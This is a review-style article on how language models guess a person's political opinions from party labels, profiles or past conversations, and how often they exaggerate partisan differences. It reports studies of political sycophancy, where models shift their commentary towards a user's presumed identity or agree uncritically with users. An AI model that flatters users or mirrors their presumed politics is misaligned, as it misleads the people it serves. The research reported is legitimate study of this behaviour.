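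When an agent guesses a person's opinion from one word, such as "conservative", the guess can be statistically sound and still be a stereotype. Suppose that 60% of conservatives oppose compulsory emissions reports. An agent that knows only the label is most likely to be right if it votes no, but if it does so for every conservative, it misrepresents 40% of them. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They use "stereotype" for the step from an identity to a presumed opinion, without implying prejudice, and warn that an accurate account of a group can ignore the individual.

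Their experiment tested the two kinds of information separately and together. Thirteen models commented on short news items about policy, such as a report that stricter air-quality rules had raised both renewable investment and manufacturers' costs. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of Pew's nine political types, some contained a first-person opinion on the issue, some contained both, and some contained neither. A panel of three models, including two of the thirteen, scored each comment from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right).

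Every model shifted towards the politics of the described group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to stated opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Kimi K2.5's score moved by 15.8 points between right-wing and left-wing identities, while a stated opinion moved it 5.2 points in the wrong direction. Llama 3.3 70B's score moved by 4.6 points for identity and 10.3 for opinion. A developer who tested Kimi only with stated opinions would miss its sensitivity to identity. The identity cue was a paragraph summarising Pew's account of the group's demographics and politics, so the models had less to infer than they would have had from the word "conservative" alone.

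Cases where a user's identity and opinion conflict are the most telling, because a faithful agent should then follow the opinion. Most models moved towards the user's stated opinion. But when a user described as a Committed Conservative expressed a left-leaning view, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. If a conservative shareholder told such an agent that she favoured emissions reports, it might argue against them. The exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain, because the judging models agreed less when a prompt contained both cues, and their scores correlated only moderately with those of human raters (0.63).

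Not every error was towards the extreme. Six of the thirteen models moved less far right for Faith and Flag Conservatives, the most right-wing type, than for Committed Conservatives. Some seemed to produce commentary about the group instead of answering from its perspective. Fu and colleagues did not have members of these groups answer the same prompts, so a 9-point shift that looks like exaggeration may not be evidence of it.

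### Guessing from a few answers

A principal's file may contain opinions on several issues but no political label. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could extend such opinions to new questions. They showed each model up to nine questions on subjects such as guns and immigration, with the answers a left-wing or right-wing person would give, then asked it yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom.

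The examples shifted most models' answers, and more examples shifted them further. The researchers then reversed the questions, so that "yes" meant less freedom. A model that had inferred the person's politics would have reversed its answers. Most of the models shifted in the wrong direction, which suggests that they had been responding to the form of the questions. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano adapted as expected in six languages. Gemma 2 2B, a small and older model, also did so in the English tests, so age and size don't fully explain the differences between models.

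Llama 3.3 70B hardly adapted in English, although it was the most responsive to opinions in Fu and colleagues' experiment. It apparently follows a user's opinion on the issue at hand but doesn't generalize from their opinions on other issues. An agent built on it might miss a principal's general outlook, while one built on GPT-5 mini might assign her an entire political platform. Bianchi and colleagues can't show which would be more accurate, because they had no benchmark from real people. Their examples also came from perfectly consistent partisans, which many principals are not.

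Simple instructions such as "Answer based on a left ideology" had little effect on most of their models, including GPT-4.1. The task may partly explain this. Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, had six small open-weight models play left-leaning or right-leaning users and rate real tweets about the war in Ukraine. For tweets without persuasion techniques, the two roles gave almost the same average rating, 3.36 and 3.43 out of 5. For tweets with slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, the left-leaning role gave 2.41 and the right-leaning role gave 3.43. The models in effect treated conservatives as more tolerant of inflammatory language. No conservatives rated the tweets, so this could be a caricature or a fair guess about these tweets.

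### Guessing from ordinary conversations

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had students rate models' guesses about their politics. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would, making 90 queries each on average. Two models then read the conversations and described each student's politics. Students rated the description at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases for GPT-4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models sometimes declined to guess, which is reasonable when a student has mostly asked about topics like coursework and recipes.

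Models also explained policies on ten political topics to each student, with and without access to the student's conversations, and the student compared the explanations. Access alone made no significant difference to how closely the explanations matched the student's views. But when a model had guessed the student's politics very accurately, its explanations matched more closely, scoring a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it had made no guess.

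Jain and colleagues regard too much of this mirroring as sycophancy. That is reasonable when a model explains public policy, since a student may want to hear the other side, but an agent voting for that student is meant to reflect the student's views. Agents may also work from notes about the user, as those on Habermolt do. The study tested such summaries only on personal advice, where they raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of uncritical agreement by 45 percentage points, compared with 12 for the full conversations. We don't know whether a summary would also make a person's politics look simpler or stronger.

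Even when users judge the explanations themselves, their ratings don't measure whether the agent overstated or understated their views. A student who found an explanation "somewhat dissimilar" to their views might have been a moderate conservative reading a hard-line proposal, or a committed conservative reading one that was too mild.

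## From a party label to policy positions

An agent that knows the person it acts for is a conservative still has to decide what position to take on a given proposal. Researchers can measure how well models do this because surveys record where conservatives and liberals stand. They usually ask a model to answer for a party or one of its members, then compare its answers with the survey. None of the models in these studies acted for a real person.

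### Distinctive traits and typical ones

People tend to treat a trait as typical of a group when it is more common there than elsewhere, even if most members lack it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this habit in the early 1970s and called it the representativeness heuristic. For example, many people think of the Irish as red-haired. Only about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, but that is over five times the share in the world as a whole.

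Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested whether language models treat political parties in the same way. Borrowing from economists who study stereotypes, they scored how representative an answer a is of a group with a likelihood ratio:

R = P(a | group) / P(a | other group)

The answer that best distinguishes one party from the other may not be the party's most common answer. On a 7-point scale of defence spending, where 7 means a great increase, Republicans were 2.36 times as likely as Democrats to answer 6, the highest ratio for any answer. But the most common Republican answer was 4, the midpoint, which 28% of them chose. A model that answers 6 for every Republican therefore exaggerates a real difference between the parties.

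The economists' formula for the size of such an exaggeration is:

predicted mean = (1 + γ) × the group's real mean − γ × the other group's real mean

Here γ (gamma) is the exaggeration coefficient. Rearranging the formula makes it easier to read:

γ = (predicted mean − real mean) / (real mean − other group's real mean)

Gamma (γ) is the error divided by the real gap between the groups, and it is positive when the error points away from the other group. If conservatives average 5.4 on the invented scale for environmental regulation and liberals average 3.2, an agent that answers 6.5 for conservatives overshoots by 1.1. That is half the real gap of 2.2, so γ is 0.5. An accurate answer gives 0, and an answer that places conservatives where liberals are gives −1. The gap the agent portrays is (1 + γ for conservatives + γ for liberals) times the real gap, so a γ of 0.5 for each group doubles it.

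### People and six older models place the parties

Jeoung and colleagues took ten policy questions from the American National Election Studies. They calculated where people who called themselves Democrats or Republicans had placed themselves on each question's scale, then asked six models to place each party on the same scales, 20 times per question. Survey respondents had also placed the parties, which gave the researchers human guesses for comparison.

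The average γ across questions was 0.44 for the human guessers. It was 0.59 for Llama 3 8B, 0.76 for Qwen2.5 72B, 0.86 for Llama 2 70B, 0.89 for GPT-4, and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. All six models are now old. The coefficients also varied widely between questions, with standard deviations between 0.71 and 2.19 for the models and 1.16 for people. This table uses three of the questions to show why. Its coefficients are for Republicans and are calculated from the rounded averages.

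| Question (7 is the conservative end) | Real Democrats | Real Republicans | People's guess | GPT-3.5's guess | γ, people | γ, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private health insurance | 3.10 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 6.90 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| More defence spending | 3.68 | 4.69 | 5.12 | 6.70 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Women's place is in the home | 2.56 | 2.83 | 3.74 | 3.60 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

The formula for the coefficient γ divides by the difference between Democrats and Republicans, so a small error can produce a large γ when the parties hardly differ. On health insurance, GPT-3.5 was wrong by two points and got a γ of 1.1. On women's rights, where the parties nearly agreed, people were wrong by less than one point and got a γ three times as large. Without that question, people's average γ falls from 0.44 to about 0.13, while GPT-4's rises to about 1.0. So people guessed fairly accurately on most questions,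 and the contrast between them and GPT-4 is stronger than the averages suggest. The contrast with Llama 2 is weaker, since its γ drops to about 0.5.

A flaw in the comparison could make both people and models seem to exaggerate. The survey's respondents placed themselves on each scale, while the guessers placed "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party". A party can hold a more extreme position than its supporters do. In the invented example of environmental regulation, the party's platform corresponds to 6.0 and the average supporter's position to 5.4. A model that correctly placed the party at 6.0 would get a γ of about 0.27 without exaggerating.

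This flaw can't explain why the models scored higher than people, because people answered the same question about parties. The survey's age might explain some of the difference. Jeoung and colleagues used answers collected between 1948 and 2020, and the human guessers were describing the parties of their own day. The prompts didn't specify a year, so the models probably described the parties of recent decades, which are further apart than those of the 1970s.

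The difference between a party and its voters still matters for the person an agent acts for, because a model that answers with the party's official line is using the party as its reference group when it should be using the party's voters.

The models exaggerated less on a questionnaire about moral values. Jeoung and colleagues used answers from 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Average γ ranged from −0.33 for Llama 3 8B, which understated the difference between the parties, to 0.90 for Qwen2.5 72B. Most models overstated Republicans' concern for loyalty and authority but were close to the truth on harm and purity. There were no human guesses to compare with the models' answers.

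A model can exaggerate for reasons other than the representativeness heuristic. Jeoung and colleagues calculated another coefficient to test for the heuristic, but by construction it is positive whenever a model overshoots, whatever the cause. Comparing two of their questions is more informative. When respondents rated themselves from liberal to conservative, the most distinctive Republican answer was also the most common one, and no model in the comparison overshot by more than 0.89 points. On defence spending, where the most distinctive answer was not the most common, the largest overshoot was 2.01 points. The heuristic would produce this pattern, though two questions are weak evidence. Jeoung and colleagues also reduced a related measure of stereotyping by changing the prompts, for example to warn the models about the heuristic.

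### Bots that answer as typical members

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations between Americans and chatbots, avoids confusing parties with their voters. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to answer as a typical Republican or a typical Democrat, without telling it what such a person believes. They gave each bot six items about the value of environmentally friendly consumption, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 is the most favourable, and calculated its average answer from the probabilities it assigned to each number. They gave the same items to 252 Republicans and 248 Democrats, who also guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer.

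| | Real average | GPT-4o's answer | Other party's average guess | γ, GPT-4o | γ, other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.728 | 3.084 | 2.16 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Democrats | 4.149 | 4.577 | 3.96 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The real gap between the parties was 0.421 points, and the gap between the bots was 1.493, about 3.5 times as large. The Republican bot overshot by 0.644 and the Democratic bot by 0.428. Dividing each error by 0.421 gives coefficients of about 1.5 and 1.0, which make the errors look bigger than they are in points on the scale because the real gap is so small. But the Republican bot's error still changes the substance of the answer, since real Republicans were moderately favourable to green consumption and the bot was almost neutral. An agent that misjudged conservatives in the same way might tell a company that the shareholder in the emissions vote has no interest in the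 environment, when she is more likely to have a mild one.

Democrats' own picture of Republicans was much less accurate than the bot's. Their average guess of 2.16 implied that Republicans opposed green consumption. After talking with the Republican bot for ten minutes about environmental policy, Democrats guessed again, and their average error fell from 1.68 points to 1.05. A caricature can evidently correct a worse one, since a guide only has to be "less wrong than the learner", as Lira Luttges and colleagues put it.

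Republicans also became more accurate about Democrats. The typical Republican's guess was off by 0.70 points before the conversation and 0.54 after it, even though the Democratic bot was 0.43 too high and Republicans' average guess had been only 0.19 too low. That average was close to the truth because some Republicans guessed much too high and others much too low, so their errors partly cancelled out. Most individual Republicans were probably further from the truth than the bot was.

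These gains come from a part of the study that had no control group, so answering the same items twice may have contributed to them. The bots seemed less of a caricature in conversation than on the questionnaire. The researchers coded only 1.5% of the bots' messages as reinforcing a stereotype of the party. One Republican bot, for instance, said it supported clean energy technologies as long as regulation didn't go too far.

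An AI agent that somewhat exaggerates a conservative's views might serve her better than a fund manager who understands conservatives poorly, but she would be better off voting herself.

People's guesses about the other party were far less accurate here than in the election survey, where the average γ was 0.44. But the two sets of guesses aren't really comparable, because the survey's respondents were judging parties, whose positions are public, and included supporters as well as opponents.

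### Newer and larger models

Models from 2026 still exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models each survey respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and had them answer the survey as that person. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of the real respondents, so differences between a party and its voters could not distort the result. The figures below show the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans as a multiple of the real gap.

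| Survey | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy questions, such as climate and taxes | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| General Social Survey, 2024 | 1.39 | 1.56 | not tested |
| Federal spending | 1.55 | 1.76 | not tested |

When Bang and colleagues compared one half of the real respondents with the other, the ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.09, so chance can't account for the models' wider gaps. Ratios of 1.39 and 2.23 mean that the coefficients for the two parties add up to about 0.4 and 1.2, compared with 2.5 for GPT-4o on green consumption. The lower sums don't establish that newer models exaggerate less, because the topics differ and the real gap on green consumption was unusually small.

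Party also explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones, both because the gap between parties was wider and because answers varied less within each party. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers varied only 41% as much within each party as real people's did. Such a model tends to misrepresent a conservative who departs from the party line on some issue, because it places the average conservative too far to the right and seldom places anyone far from that average.

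GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme of the three models on every measure, although it is the most capable. This may be partly because it answered all 14 questions at once and with little reasoning, while the other two answered them one at a time. A model may answer more consistently when all its earlier answers are in its context.

Older experiments compared models of different sizes from the same family. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), seven models took the Political Compass Test while playing 200,000 invented people. The researchers then added a label, such as "right leaning authoritarian", to each person's description. The label shifted Qwen2.5 7B's scores by 1.59 points on the economic axis and 1.36 on the social axis, both of which run from −10 to 10. It shifted the 72-billion-parameter version's scores by 5.55 and 6.88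 points.

Bernardelle and colleagues had no answers from real people to compare with, so the large model could have moved too far or the small one too little. The small model certainly made mistakes, such as moving 2.83 points to the right on economics when its label was "left leaning libertarian".

*Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compares how many Democrats and Republicans people said they were exposed to with what models predicted for them. The smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, underestimated Republican voters' exposure to other Republicans, while the larger Qwen2.5 72B overestimated it. Nobody has run a test that isolates the effect of size in current models, but there is little reason to expect a more capable model to correct the problem by itself.

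### Are conservatives represented worse?

Several studies find larger errors for conservatives than for liberals. Not all of them find caricature, because a model can also err by making conservatives too moderate.

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines in 2022. The models saw each person's party and five other characteristics. All three were less accurate for Republicans on the question of whether vaccines are safe, which people answered on a 5-point scale.

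| Model | Average error, Democrats | Average error, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 1.62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 1.23 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% of all respondents would deny that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did. Its errors grew most steeply towards the Republican end of the party scale, so it probably misclassified many ordinary Republicans as vaccine sceptics. GPT-5.4 mini made the opposite mistake, predicting that every respondent would agree that vaccines are safe, and so missed the doubts that some Republicans had. Both models were less accurate for Republicans, but only Claude's errors look like a caricature.

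Republicans may also have been harder to predict because they disagreed more among themselves. Still, a simple statistical model using the same six characteristics predicted better than Claude, with an average error of 0.70 over all respondents, compared with 0.97 for Claude.

The second question was how much confidence people had in the federal government's oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety. Relative to the length of the scale, real Democrats and Republicans differed more on it than on the first question, but the models' errors differed much less by party. Only Gemini 3 Flash's errors clearly rose with Republican identification. So a model can misrepresent conservatives on one vaccine question and still be about equally accurate for both parties on another.

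Moral questionnaires give a similar result for older models. *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to respond to moral statements on a 6-point scale as a liberal or a conservative. The average scores for the five moral foundations were within 0.3 points of real liberals' averages with the liberal prompt, but 0.44 to 0.80 points away from real conservatives' averages with the conservative prompt. *Political Bias in LLMs* (Münker, 2025) also found that open models failed to match real conservatives in particular.

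In Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' results, the models overstated conservatives' concern for loyalty and authority, as a caricature would, since conservatives care more about both than liberals do. But the models also overstated conservatives' concern for harm and fairness, which a caricature would understate because conservatives score lower than liberals on both. Prompting the models with the conservative label barely changed their default answers, apart from a modest shift on fairness.

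In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), most agents that imitated Republican social media users without seeing their earlier posts sounded less consistently Republican than the real users. But exaggeration was common once the agents had those posts to imitate.

In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer as a Democrat and as a Republican, on a scale from −3 to 3. As a Democrat, it agreed strongly with six "Democratic" statements, averaging 2.84. As a Republican, it averaged only 0.90 on six "Republican" ones, and its answers varied much more. The study had no human benchmark for these answers. Although the difference could mean that GPT-4o had a weak grasp of Republican views, mild and variable agreement may be more faithful than strong agreement. Many Republicans would reject two of the Republican statements, that no one can feel naturally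 homosexual and that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers.

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) covers a wider range of opinion polls. Errors in the predicted average grew with distance from the political centre on both sides, and they grew about five times as much for very conservative people as for very liberal ones.

Other results, however, show larger errors for the left. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), five models made predictions about members of the European Parliament. They were most accurate for centrist groups and more accurate for the far right than for the far left, possibly because far-right speeches are more uniform and direct. When Jeoung and colleagues ran GPT-4 at several randomness settings, it placed Democrats about 1.4 to 1.5 points too far left and Republicans only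 about half a point too far right.

Models seem to be less accurate about conservatives more often than about liberals, at least in the United States, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that they push conservatives further towards the extreme than they push liberals. If a developer moved every conservative principal's answers towards the centre, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would become more accurate on vaccine safety, but GPT-5.4 mini would become less accurate.

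## From a personal profile to one person's opinions

The shareholder might tell her agent about her education, finances, values and opinions on other subjects as well as her party, and expect the extra detail to help it represent her more faithfully. Researchers have tested this by giving models detailed profiles of real people and comparing the models' answers with those people's own. The extra detail made the models slightly better at telling people apart, but they still relied too heavily on a few facts. The models in these studies answered survey questions and did not act for the people they imitated.

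### Comparing a model with one real person

Like Bang and colleagues, these studies use a matched design. Researchers build each simulated respondent from facts about one real person and hold back some of that person's answers for comparison. They can also use ordinary statistics to predict the real answers from the same facts, which shows how much those facts reveal about people.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, short profiles of American respondents that included their party and political views. They compared the models with a lookup table that returned the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. At best, the models tied with the table. On questions about values from a survey of 63 countries, where the profiles had no political label, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate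 than a simple statistical baseline. Such baselines have an advantage because they learn from real answers to the same questions. An agent facing a new shareholder proposal would not have those answers.

Politics also shaped the models' answers far more than it shapes real people's. Political views explained only about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. This is over-determination, in which a profile predicts a model's answers more strongly than it predicts those of real people with that profile. Banks are a striking case because left and right barely differ on them. But Chen and colleagues found some exaggeration for nearly every pairing of a question with a demographic trait, and the larger models were at least as prone to it as the smallest.

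### Thirty-one facts about each person

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) used much fuller profiles. They described 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Each profile contained 31 facts: the person's country, nine details such as age, education and health, and ratings of 21 values, such as caring for nature or following traditions. The profiles did not include a party or a position on a left–right scale. The models then answered 15 questions on subjects such as immigration, redistribution, climate change and authority.

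| Measure (average over 15 questions) | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the matched person's answers | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Variation the profile accounts for (human variance = 1) | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variation the profile leaves unexplained (same units) | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Effective dimensions | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's answers rose and fell exactly in line with those of the people it imitated, and 0 would mean no relationship. A regression trained on other respondents' answers, using the same 31 facts, reached 0.44. The profiles therefore contained information that the models did not use or used badly.

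The second row of the table measures over-determination. If the variance of real people's answers to a question is 1, the profile accounts for only 0.192 of it, so people who look alike on all 31 facts still disagree a great deal. For the models, Suchecki and Florès calculated:

profile-driven variation = share of the model's variance that the profile predicts × (variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers)

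GPT-5-mini's answers had 0.615 times the variance of people's, and the profile accounted for 73% of that variance. Gemini's had 0.872 times the variance of people's, and the profile accounted for 70%. Averaged over the questions, the profile accounted for 2.4 times as much variance in GPT-5-mini's answers as in people's, and 3.2 times as much in Gemini's.

Over-determination can occur without flattening. When asked whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn, both models gave answers that varied more than people's did. The profile-driven part of that variation alone was about 1.22, which is more than the total variation among real respondents.

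The number of effective dimensions measures how independent the answers to different questions are. It equals (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the amount of variation along one independent pattern of answers. It would be 15 if no answer helped to predict any other, and 1 if all the answers rose and fell together. Real people scored nearly ten and the models about five, so a few of a simulated person's opinions predict much of the rest. Each question went to the model in a fresh conversation, so the models weren't adjusting later answers to fit earlier ones. Some of the questions, such as the one about life satisfaction, have little to do with ideology. Still, an agent with the same tendency would probably present its principal's politics as more consistent than they are.

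### The facts that decide the answer

The models relied most on whichever fact was closest in meaning to the question. A person's rating of equal treatment made up 67% of the profile's influence on support for reducing income differences for GPT-5-mini, but 14% for real people, for whom the country they lived in mattered most. If the shareholder's file recorded that caring for nature was unimportant to her, an agent might treat that as almost enough to decide the emissions vote. But she could still want the report, perhaps to learn the risks of her investment.

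Suchecki and Florès tested this reliance by withholding the three most influential facts for each question from 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's profiles. The profile then explained about half as much of the variation in answers, whether they deleted the three lines or marked them "not recorded". About 53% of the answers changed, compared with 29.5% when they asked the same question again with the full profile.

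The answers became less varied, whereas an unsure model might have given more varied ones. The share of profiles that received the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%, and the remaining 28 facts gained influence. On whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, for example, the model had relied mainly on the person's country and on how much they valued equality and understanding different people. Without those facts, the best predictor of its answer was how much the person liked trying new things.

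Suchecki and Florès consider it a serious failing that the answers gave no sign of missing information. But they prompted the model to return only one of the listed options, so it could not express doubt. An agent that could ask its principal a question, or abstain, might behave differently.

Asking the model again didn't restore the missing variety either. When GPT-5-mini answered each question three times for the same 1,000 people, 70.5% of the pairs of answers were identical. The variance between attempts was 0.098 times the variance among real people, or about 12% of the 0.808 that profiles leave unexplained. Even a much more random model would be no more faithful, because its departures from the typical answer would be unrelated to the principal's own.

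### Do models give the typical answer for a profile?

Suchecki and Florès conclude that a model answers roughly as a typical person with the profile would. They estimated that typical answer with a regression on the human data. The models' answers correlated with it at 0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the real people's answers.

The distances between the answers give the idea weaker support. In units of human variance, the average squared distance from the typical answer for a profile was 0.81 for real people, 0.83 for Gemini and 0.77 for GPT-5-mini. The models came clearly closer than real people only after Suchecki and Florès corrected each model's average error on each question, which reduced the distances to 0.59 for Gemini and 0.43 for GPT-5-mini. Even then, the models were farther away than if they had given everyone the overall average answer, which the figures imply would have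 produced a distance of only about 0.2. The models were therefore responding to differences between profiles that matter less, or in other ways, among real people. An agent with this fault could misrepresent both the shareholder and the average person with her profile.

### Noise in people's own answers

People don't always give the same answer twice, because they misread questions, change their minds or waver between a 6 and a 7. Some of the apparent individuality in the human data is therefore noise, and an agent can represent someone faithfully without reproducing it.

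Suchecki and Florès checked how much noise in people's answers it would take to explain their result. To correct for noise, they divided the share of variation that the profile predicts by the answers' reliability, which is the share of variation that is stable. If human answers had a reliability of 0.70, the profile would predict 27% of the stable variation among people. The equivalent for GPT-5-mini, corrected with its own repeated answers, is 88%. The gap would disappear on a typical question only if human reliability were about 0.22, which would make more than three-quarters of the variation noise. That seems implausible, but the reliability of the human answers is an assumption, since each respondent took the survey only once.

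Noise in people's answers also lowers the correlation between a model and the person it imitates. With a reliability of 0.70, correcting for this noise would raise Gemini's correlation from 0.28 to about 0.33. But noise can't explain why the models did worse than the regression, because both were predicting the same noisy answers.

### Five hundred answers about each person

Thirty-one facts may be too few. A digital twin is a model given detailed data about one real person to predict that person's answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made twins by giving GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, with 1,784 of the participants and their twins.

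| What the model knew | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 background facts, including party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers, including those 14 facts | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's length. The hundreds of extra answers improved the correlation but made no significant difference to accuracy. For example, suppose two people of similar background answer 2 and 4 on a 7-point scale. A model given only their background might predict 3 for both, while their twins might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the twins get the order right. Similarly, an agent could correctly predict that the shareholder is more open to regulation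 than other conservatives and still be wrong about her position.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's, with a smaller standard deviation on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a persona given only the 14 background facts than to the real person's. Peng and colleagues see this as a sign of stereotyping, though some resemblance was to be expected because the same model wrote the answers for both the twin and the persona.

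The correlation of 0.20 may be low partly because people are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues also trained a standard machine-learning model on the full profiles and on up to 650 other people's answers to the same question, and its average correlation stayed below 0.29. A person's answers to 500 questions apparently reveal little about their answer to an unrelated one, so 0.20 is closer to the achievable level than it looks.

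Changing the model made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. All these models are older than the current generation. More reasoning may not help either. Suchecki and Florès cite a September 2026 Pew test in which models matched people's answers about equally often at low, medium and high reasoning settings.

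The kind of information may matter more than the amount. An earlier study, which both papers discuss, built agents from two-hour interviews, and those agents predicted people's survey answers better than agents with only demographic facts. Peng and colleagues point out that the interviews aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the survey's subject matter they covered. Such overlap would be an advantage for someone choosing what to tell an agent. A principal's comments on emissions reports give her agent better evidence for the vote than hundreds of answers about her personality.

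### Twins that are too consistent

One of the 19 studies tested a political opinion directly. Peng and colleagues asked 400 Americans and their AI twins whether the government should regulate pricing practices, and whether it should ban firms from separating mandatory fees from the advertised price. The scale for support ran from 1 to 7, and the scale for ideology from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative). Each step towards the conservative end went with 0.44 points less support for regulation among the people and 0.97 points less among their twins, a difference more than twice as large.

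Most of the exaggeration was on the left, because the twins also favoured regulation more than people did on average. The results imply that the twin of someone two steps more liberal than average was about 1.5 points too favourable to regulation, while the twin of someone two steps more conservative than average was about 0.6 points too hostile to it. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model relied on familiar associations, such as conservatism with free markets. This would explain why ideology influenced the twins' views too much, but not why the twins favoured regulation more in general.

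The same people and twins also rated how fair various fees were. Their average ratings were almost identical, at 3.28 for people and 3.27 for twins, but the standard deviation of the twins' ratings was half that of the people's.

Other results were more mixed. When choosing news articles to share, twins gave an article's political slant far more weight than people did. But people disliked donors who gave money to both parties, while twins were more forgiving and sometimes approved, which is the opposite of what a caricature of a partisan would do.

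*Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* found a similar mixture in simulated friendships, where personas chose friends from among one another. With Llama 3.1 70B, partisans had more friends from their own party and fewer from the other than the real respondents reported, with differences of more than one point on a 5-point scale. Mistral 7B mainly gave personas of all parties too few Republican friends. Two networks with the same overall degree of political sorting could also give the same persona quite different friends, so matching the overall degree didn't ensure that each persona's friendships were realistic. The personas could choose only from a pool of 100, which limits how closely their friendships could match anyone's real ones.

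### Departures from the party line

Suppose that the shareholder's fund votes on ten proposals, and that the typical conservative would reject all of them. She would reject eight of them too, but she favours the other two, which call for emissions reports and a limit on executive pay. An agent that always votes as the typical conservative would get eight of the ten votes right, which looks accurate, but it would get both votes wrong where she differs from the typical conservative. A fund could do equally well by applying one standard policy to all its conservative investors, without knowing anything else about them.

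Departures like hers are normal. Pew Research Center notes that studies have found AI-generated survey answers understate how much the public disagrees. This loss of variety is in itself an error for a pollster, but it may not be for an agent, which has to make a best guess for each principal, because best guesses vary less than real opinions do. A regression that made good use of the 31 facts would produce answers with only about a fifth of the variance of people's. The agent's mistake would be to treat such a guess as the principal's known opinion.

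More background facts seem unlikely to solve this problem, though personas built from latent attitudes (underlying dispositions inferred from a person's answers) may do better than lists of traits. The most useful information for the agent is where the principal disagrees with people like her. If the shareholder tells the agent that she favours emissions reports, it no longer has to infer her view. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, most of the models moved towards a user's stated opinion when it conflicted with the views of the user's political group.

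## How agents write when they speak for a partisan

An agent can get a person's position right and still misrepresent her through its tone, or by bringing up politics more often than she would. If the shareholder's agent posted a comment about the emissions proposal, other investors would assume the tone was hers. In most research on this kind of writing, models imitate social media users who never asked for an agent. One study comes closer to delegation because it examines people who probably used ChatGPT to write their own political comments.

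### Replies in place of 1,186 X users

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues compared models with 1,186 real users of X (formerly Twitter). They took these users' replies to other people's posts during the 2024 US presidential election and had six models answer the same posts in the users' place. The models were a larger and a smaller one from each of the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Newer models have since replaced them.

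An automatic classifier labelled messages as pro-Republican, pro-Democratic or neutral. The researchers averaged the labels of at least 50 of each person's earlier posts to score their leaning from −1 (strongly Democratic) to +1 (strongly Republican). Some agents received only this score, with a note that values near 1 meant right-leaning views such as support for Trump. Others received the person's username, biography and 30 past posts, but no score. All agents had to keep their replies under about 100 characters.

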